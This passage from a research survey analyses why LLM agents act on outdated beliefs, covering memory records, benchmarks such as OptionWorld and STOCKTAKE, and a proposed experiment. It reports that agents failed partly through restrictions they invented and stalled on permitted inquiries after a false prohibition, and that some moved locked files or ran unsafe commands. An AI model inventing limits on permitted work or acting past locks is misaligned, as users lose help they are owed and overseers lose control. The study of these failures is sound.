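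Checking whether a file has changed before editing it addresses outdated information more directly. According to Southbridge Research's *File Editing AI Assisted Code Modification*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, the editing tool records a file's last-modified time when the agent reads it. If that time has changed when the agent tries to edit the file, the tool blocks the edit and prompts the agent to read the file again. It also blocks edits to files the agent has never read.

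Keeping the current state outside the model can work even if the agent doesn't suspect a change. In the clinic task, Claude Opus 5 mostly ignored a reminder to verify the session, but a booking form that rejected outdated details would have prevented it from booking with them. Similarly, a tool for sending invitations could refuse to send them if the calendar entry had changed since the agent read it.

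However, the guard compares the times only for the file that the agent is about to edit, while a change to one program file may depend on what the agent read in another. For invitations, the developer would have to specify in the tool that they depend on the calendar. The file could also still change in the short gap between the check and the edit.

### Records that go out of date

A record that the agent writes itself can't include a change the agent doesn't know about, and it can make matters worse, as outdated notes did for Qwen3-8B in the file system task. Consistency checks can't catch an unannounced room change, because "the meeting is in room 4" contradicts nothing that the agent has seen. A probabilistic record is better in one respect, because the probability it assigns to room 4 falls with time.

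Records go out of date even when software maintains them. Patel notes that updates to the user profile in Google's Gemini can take days, and that ChatGPT's memory handled outdated information correctly 75.1 per cent of the time in OpenAI's own tests, up from 9.4 per cent in 2024. If an authoritative source already exists, it may be better not to copy the fact. The calendar records the current room, so the agent could note where to look up the room instead of the room itself.

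An agent with a correct record can still act incorrectly. In STALE, a prototype that revised its notes still failed most of the ordinary tasks. Agents may also need to compare the record with the action they plan, much as they compare expectations with observations in the estimate-verify-update procedure.

Keeping only the present state can also leave a model unable to answer questions about the past. Zhou and colleagues found that a model did much worse on such questions when old records were hidden. A memory system can lose this information even without deliberate deletion. SimpleMem, for example, merges similar passages and drops apparent repetition, but successive versions of a document are mostly repetition, and the small differences between them are what matter. Lee and colleagues found that SimpleMem often failed to keep track of which version a fact came from.

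Models became much better at recovering states from far back in the history when Lee and colleagues added a date and time to each fact and each question. An agent could therefore keep a short record of what is currently true and a separate, dated history that it opens only when needed.

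## Which evidence would tell the explanations apart

Showing an agent the current state can prevent a stale belief because the agent no longer has to look again, work out what a change implies, or pick the latest value from among old ones. So even if the fix works, we don't know which of these the agent had failed to do.

Failed runs aren't much more revealing. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions about long chat histories, along with every conversation needed to answer them. It got 36 wrong. Two language models from different families judged the errors, and both attributed 16 of them to the model using an outdated or incomplete version of facts it had been given. Where human reviewers disagreed with the judges, they found fewer such errors. When the judges tried to explain why the model had used the wrong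 value, they agreed with each other about as often as they would have by guessing.

Fan and colleagues built test conversations in which they control what could lead a model to a wrong answer. Each scenario is a list of events, such as a rule, a change and an exception, and a program replays the list to get the right answer. The program also applies flawed strategies, such as trusting the most frequently mentioned value or repeating an old total without recalculating it. If a model gives the same wrong answer as one of these strategies, it may have used that strategy. It could also have reached that answer in another way, so the method narrows down the cause without proving it. In some scenarios the old value is still right, which catches systems that discard old information too readily.

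### Where the explanations disagree

If an old value outcompetes the current one at recall, the current value should still be available inside the model when the error occurs. Guo and colleagues found that it was after simple overwrites. In 1966 Tulving and Pearlstone drew a similar distinction between available and accessible memories, after category names helped people recall words they had otherwise missed. If the model never worked out the new state, or never read about the change, it won't contain the current value. If it hasn't updated its representation of the situation, the current value may appear only when someone asks about it.

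Asking an agent about the current state is not a neutral test, though, because the agent may answer correctly through a process it doesn't use to choose its actions. Mouseli and Moayedi copied internal activity between two versions of a history that differed in the state of one lock. The model's answer about the lock depended mostly on its processing of the question, while its next command depended more on the earlier history.

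The explanations also differ in what should make errors more frequent. If interference is the cause, errors should increase with every overwrite, even in texts of equal length. Errors from missing updates should increase with the number of dependent steps. Tang and colleagues found that a model's tag for a removed object stays within the phrase that mentions the removal and doesn't accumulate over later operations, so each extra operation leaves more to combine at the end. Errors from an unrevised picture should be most common when no sentence states what a change means for the task. If the agent never looks again, errors should depend on how long ago it looked and how fast the fact changes, however clear the text is.

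An agent that states the new value and then acts on the old one must have seen the new value. The situation-model explanation predicts this behaviour, but interference from an old draft could also cause it, as could a question that prompts the agent to work out the room. The table shows what each explanation predicts if experimenters change one thing about the task.

| Change to the task | Old value wins at recall | New state never worked out | Picture not revised | Agent never looks again |
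|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old values | Large gain | No gain, and harm if the agent needs the old value to work out the new one | Small gain, because conclusions drawn from the old value remain | No gain, unless the gap prompts a check |
| Add reasoning before the action | Gain if the reasoning looks for the latest value | Large gain | Gain only if the reasoning reaches the changed fact | No gain, unless it leads to a check |
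| State the implication of what the agent has read | Small gain from another mention of the current value | Large gain | Large gain for that fact, less for facts that depend on it | Nothing to state, because the agent has read nothing new |
| Show the current value just before the action | Gain, but less with many old values | Large gain | Right value, but related details may be wrong | Large gain |

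The last row does little to distinguish the explanations. In *EnvOS*, the best evidence that Claude Opus 5 had failed to look again is that it seldom reopened the clinic's page, not that it succeeded when the location was on the screen. Deleting old values and stating the implication are more informative together, because deletion should mainly help if the problem is interference, while stating the implication should mainly help if the model never made the update.

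Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Reasoning greatly reduced unsafe commands in Mouseli and Moayedi's file system. But when Fan and colleagues turned it on for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on 50 questions fell from 84 to 76 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. They conclude that the problem isn't a lack of reasoning, though 50 questions are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Reasoning may also help less when a question doesn't involve a series of changes that depend on one another.

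A structured account of the current state raised the accuracy of six memory and search systems by 32 to 67 percentage points on its developers' own benchmark. A control with equally long and costly prompts suggests that 15 to 32 of those points came from the structure and the rest from the added text. The approach sets outdated values aside and tracks which figures depend on them. It therefore combines ideas from several rows of the table, so its success doesn't favour any one explanation.

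Mouseli and Moayedi gave their agents a correct table of locks, and the agents still moved locked files. None of the explanations compared here predicts that result. An agent can apparently have up-to-date information and still act badly for some other reason.

### Agents that know and do not act

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents that looked after simulated people's affairs for 60 days at a time without a list of tasks. In one case, an agent had to notice that an insurer listed a premium as unpaid although an earlier bank receipt showed the payment, and then protect the user's cover before a deadline. The most successful agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, dealt with 61.6 per cent of such matters.

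In 1,038 of 2,096 failures (49.5 per cent), the agent had obtained all the main facts in time. It could have lost them before it needed them, so Zhang and colleagues also checked the runs for which they had kept the agents' inputs. In 460 of the 1,295 failures among those runs (35.5 per cent), the facts were still in the last input before the deadline.

Most of these failures probably didn't come from stale beliefs. Of the 1,936 failures the researchers classified, only 6.4 per cent were mainly errors in tracking or updating the state of the task. Another 21.3 per cent were failures to choose or adapt an action, and 18.9 per cent came from restrictions the agents had invented. But failures in these other categories can also involve stale beliefs. One agent sought clarification on day 10, when its contact was unavailable. The contact was available again by day 15, a week before the deadline,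 but the agent didn't try again. If it still assumed that nobody could answer, it had a stale belief, although the researchers present the case as a failure to act.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how often a single false note would block an action. In the note, they wrongly told Qwen3-Max that it must not contact anyone about a matter. It made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 attempts, and in 8 of 60 when they reworded the note without changing its meaning. When they corrected the note, it made the inquiry every time. In another version, they reordered the records and announced that a temporary wait was over, and inquiries recovered even though the false note remained. An outdated note could presumably block an agent in the same way, although this note had never been true and so wasn't a stale belief.

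Unused evidence was common in a different set of failures too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 per cent of them, something in the record contradicted the agents' error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88 per cent of those cases, or about three fifths of all the failures. However, a language model classified the failures, and most of the errors were poor decisions or invented facts that had never been true.

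*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measured knowledge and action separately. Four models each managed an importer's stock for 26 weeks while problems such as a congested port or a failing supplier came and went. The models saw only symptoms, such as longer waits for a berth. Before every order they had to write their reasons, and another language model checked whether those reasons named the real problem.

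The skill score compares the model's total cost with the costs of two simple programs:

skill = (C_base − C_model) / (C_base − C_reference)

The base program ignores all symptoms. The reference program keeps probabilities for the hidden problems, much like Kaelbling and colleagues' ideal agent, and uses only the symptoms the model sees. In one run, the base program spent $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the base program, the model saved $562 and the reference program saved $2,169, so the model's score is 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the model would have done better to ignore the symptoms.

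| Model | Problems named (per cent) | Skill score | Correctly diagnosed weeks that ended out of stock, in long disruptions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 0.62 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 0.49 | 43 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | −0.13 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | −0.23 | 40 |

The models recognised problems about equally well, usually in the week the problems began, but the cost of their decisions differed enormously. Part of the gap between the models and the reference program may still come from a difference in information, because the program had the exact probabilities and the models had only a description in words.

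The last column is weaker evidence that models fail to act on what they know. Sea freight takes at least three weeks, so an empty shelf may result from an earlier decision. All four models also ran out of stock more often in bad weeks they had diagnosed than in those they had missed. Deb and Krishnan attribute this to severity, since the worst weeks are both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. Counting shortages also misses over-ordering. During a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ordered 80 units on top of 117 already on their way, although customers bought about 20 a week, and it was still paying for that order after the canal had reopened.

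Claude Sonnet 5 made a mistake that looks more like an unrevised situation model, in which an agent takes in a change but doesn't apply it to the things that depend on it. The agent described the congestion at the port but still counted 104 units in transit as stock it could rely on, though many of them were stuck behind that congestion. It ordered nothing, although its shelves had been empty for two weeks. Poor planning could explain the same decision, so a mismatch between an agent's statements and its actions isn't enough to confirm the situation-model explanation.

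### How far the comparison with people holds

Three of the four explanations come from research on people, whose memory differs from a model's context. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave people and models the same short stories about objects that characters carry from place to place. They recruited 48 people. After excluding those who scored below 50 per cent on a task, they analysed 41 people who wrote their own answers and 43 who chose from given ones. Most people were in both groups.

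The simplest stories had one object in one place, and the hardest that people read had three objects moving among three places. People's accuracy fell from 87.2 to 65.0 per cent when they wrote their answers and from 89.0 to 76.0 per cent when they chose from options. A recent mention of the object in the story made no clear difference. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed near 100 per cent throughout.

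People had up to 40 seconds to read each story and then had to answer from memory, while the models had every word in their context. A fairer comparison would let people keep the story open and limit their time to answer. The results also don't distinguish interference from updating, because the numbers of objects, places and moves all increased together in the harder stories.

The stories were also too short to show the large models' limits. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B still gave some old values when a single variable had 64 of them. Smaller models did worse as the stories became more complex, much as people did. Scores fell by 18 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and by 7 points for the 13-billion-parameter version. Drożdż and Heilbron call this a human-like effect, but similar scores don't show that people and models fail for the same reason.

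In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) show that scores can be misleading. They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. One task tests updating directly. People read that Alice lives in New York, later read that she has moved to Boston, and regularly answer questions about who lives where. The models were nearly perfect on all ten tasks. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memory made little difference on most tasks.

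The researchers then made each model compress what it had read into four notes and answer from the notes alone. This brought the models' scores closer to people's, but their mistakes were different. When people recalled a list of digits and got one wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71 per cent of the time. The figure was 94 per cent for models with four notes, because they often cut the end off the list. An agent that works from a compressed history may therefore remember about as much as a person but make different kinds of mistakes.

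Chattaraj and Raj also found that old values disrupted models' memory for new ones more than new values disrupted their memory for old ones, whereas people usually show the opposite pattern. The human research may therefore be only a loose metaphor for what models do. A person who forgets room 7 no longer has it in mind, but a model with "room 7" in its context can't forget it in that sense.

But a model with the text in view still has to choose which value to use. Someone with sixteen printed emails about one meeting has to find the latest, and could easily copy the room from an older one. Similarly, a model's attention has to divide a fixed total weight among the rooms. For both people and models, old values cause the most trouble when they share a cue with the current value, and much less when they belong to something else. The need to choose can explain that result without assuming that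 models forget.

The comparison is weaker for updating, where the human evidence consists mostly of delays rather than errors. Human experiments are still useful for designing tests of agents. For example, a test can vary the number of old values while keeping the length of the text constant, and the results are informative whether or not a model's memory works like a person's.

### Which failure matters most

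An agent succeeds only if the news reaches it, it works out the new state, it selects the current value and it acts on that value. If each of these has its own probability, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(arrives) · P(worked out) · P(selected) · P(acted on)

Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities are 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.65. Perfect selection would raise this to 0.72, and perfect inference to 0.81. Making the weakest stage perfect helps most, because making a stage perfect divides the total by that stage's probability.

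Showing the current value makes arrival and inference certain, which gives 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. If it also stops old values from competing, the result is 0.95. Showing the value can therefore look like the best remedy regardless of which stage was weakest.

The calculation assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that failing one doesn't change the chance of failing another, and that the agent never succeeds by luck after failing a stage. Independence is doubtful, because a long and confusing history probably makes both inference and selection harder. Suppose that in separate tests the agent passes inference 80 per cent of the time and selection 90 per cent. If the stages are independent, it passes both 72 per cent of the time. If it fails inference on every history where it fails selection, it passes both 80 per cent of the time, and perfect selection wouldn't raise that rate.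 Separate tests can't distinguish these cases, so an experiment has to vary the difficulty of inference and selection together.

### One experiment for all four explanations

An experiment could use the meeting invitation as its single task. The agent would have a calendar, an inbox and a floor plan, and it would have to send an invitation that gives the right room and floor. The experimenters would vary four things, each with two versions, and test all 16 combinations:

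- The meeting has had either one or sixteen named rooms before the final change. In the version with one room, fifteen messages about a different meeting keep the text equally long.
- The final change is either a message that names the new room or three messages that each move the meeting three rooms along. Two unrelated messages accompany the plain statement to keep the number of messages the same.
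- The final messages either appear in the agent's context or wait in the calendar until the agent opens it.
- The agent either sends the invitation straight away or first writes down how things stand.

Just before each invitation goes out, the experimenters would copy the run and ask the copy where the meeting is. The original run would continue without the question, so the question couldn't help the agent. They would choose room numbers so that an agent that misses one or two of the three moves names a room that appears nowhere in its text.

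If interference is the cause, the agent should make more errors with sixteen earlier rooms, even when the last message names the new one, and most of the wrong invitations should name one of this meeting's old rooms. If the agent fails to work out new states, three dependent moves should cause more errors than one plain statement, and many invitations should name a room from partway through the moves. If the agent hasn't revised its situation model, the copy should answer correctly while the invitation names an old room, or the invitation should give the right room with the old floor. If the agent doesn't look again, errors should occur mainly when the messages are left in the calendar, and only in runs where the agent never opened the calendar.

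The fourth comparison, with and without reasoning, helps interpret cases that fit two of these descriptions. An agent that answers correctly only when asked may not have worked out the room until the question prompted it to. If so, writing down the current state should help most after three dependent moves. If it helps just as much after one plain statement, a missing calculation is unlikely to be the whole problem.

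Combining the conditions also tests the assumption that their effects are independent. Suppose sixteen earlier rooms cut success to 90 per cent of its usual rate and dependent moves cut it to 80 per cent. If the effects are independent, both together should cut it to 72 per cent. A lower figure would mean that the difficulties make each other worse, as they may have done when Qwen3-8B confused one toggle of a lock with another.

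With 50 runs of each combination, a model would do the task 800 times. Each main comparison would compare 400 runs with the other 400, with a margin of error of about six or seven percentage points. Comparisons between single combinations would be much less certain.

The experiment would also need controls. In some runs, the last message should move a different meeting, to catch agents that always use the newest room number. The agent should be free to leave the room blank or ask the organiser. A separate question should test the arithmetic.

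A small open model and a leading one would probably give different results. Researchers could probe the small model for the current room as it writes the old one. The leading model might make no errors with sixteen plainly stated rooms, and researchers might need hundreds before the number made any difference. They would likely learn more about that model by comparing messages in the context with messages waiting in the calendar.
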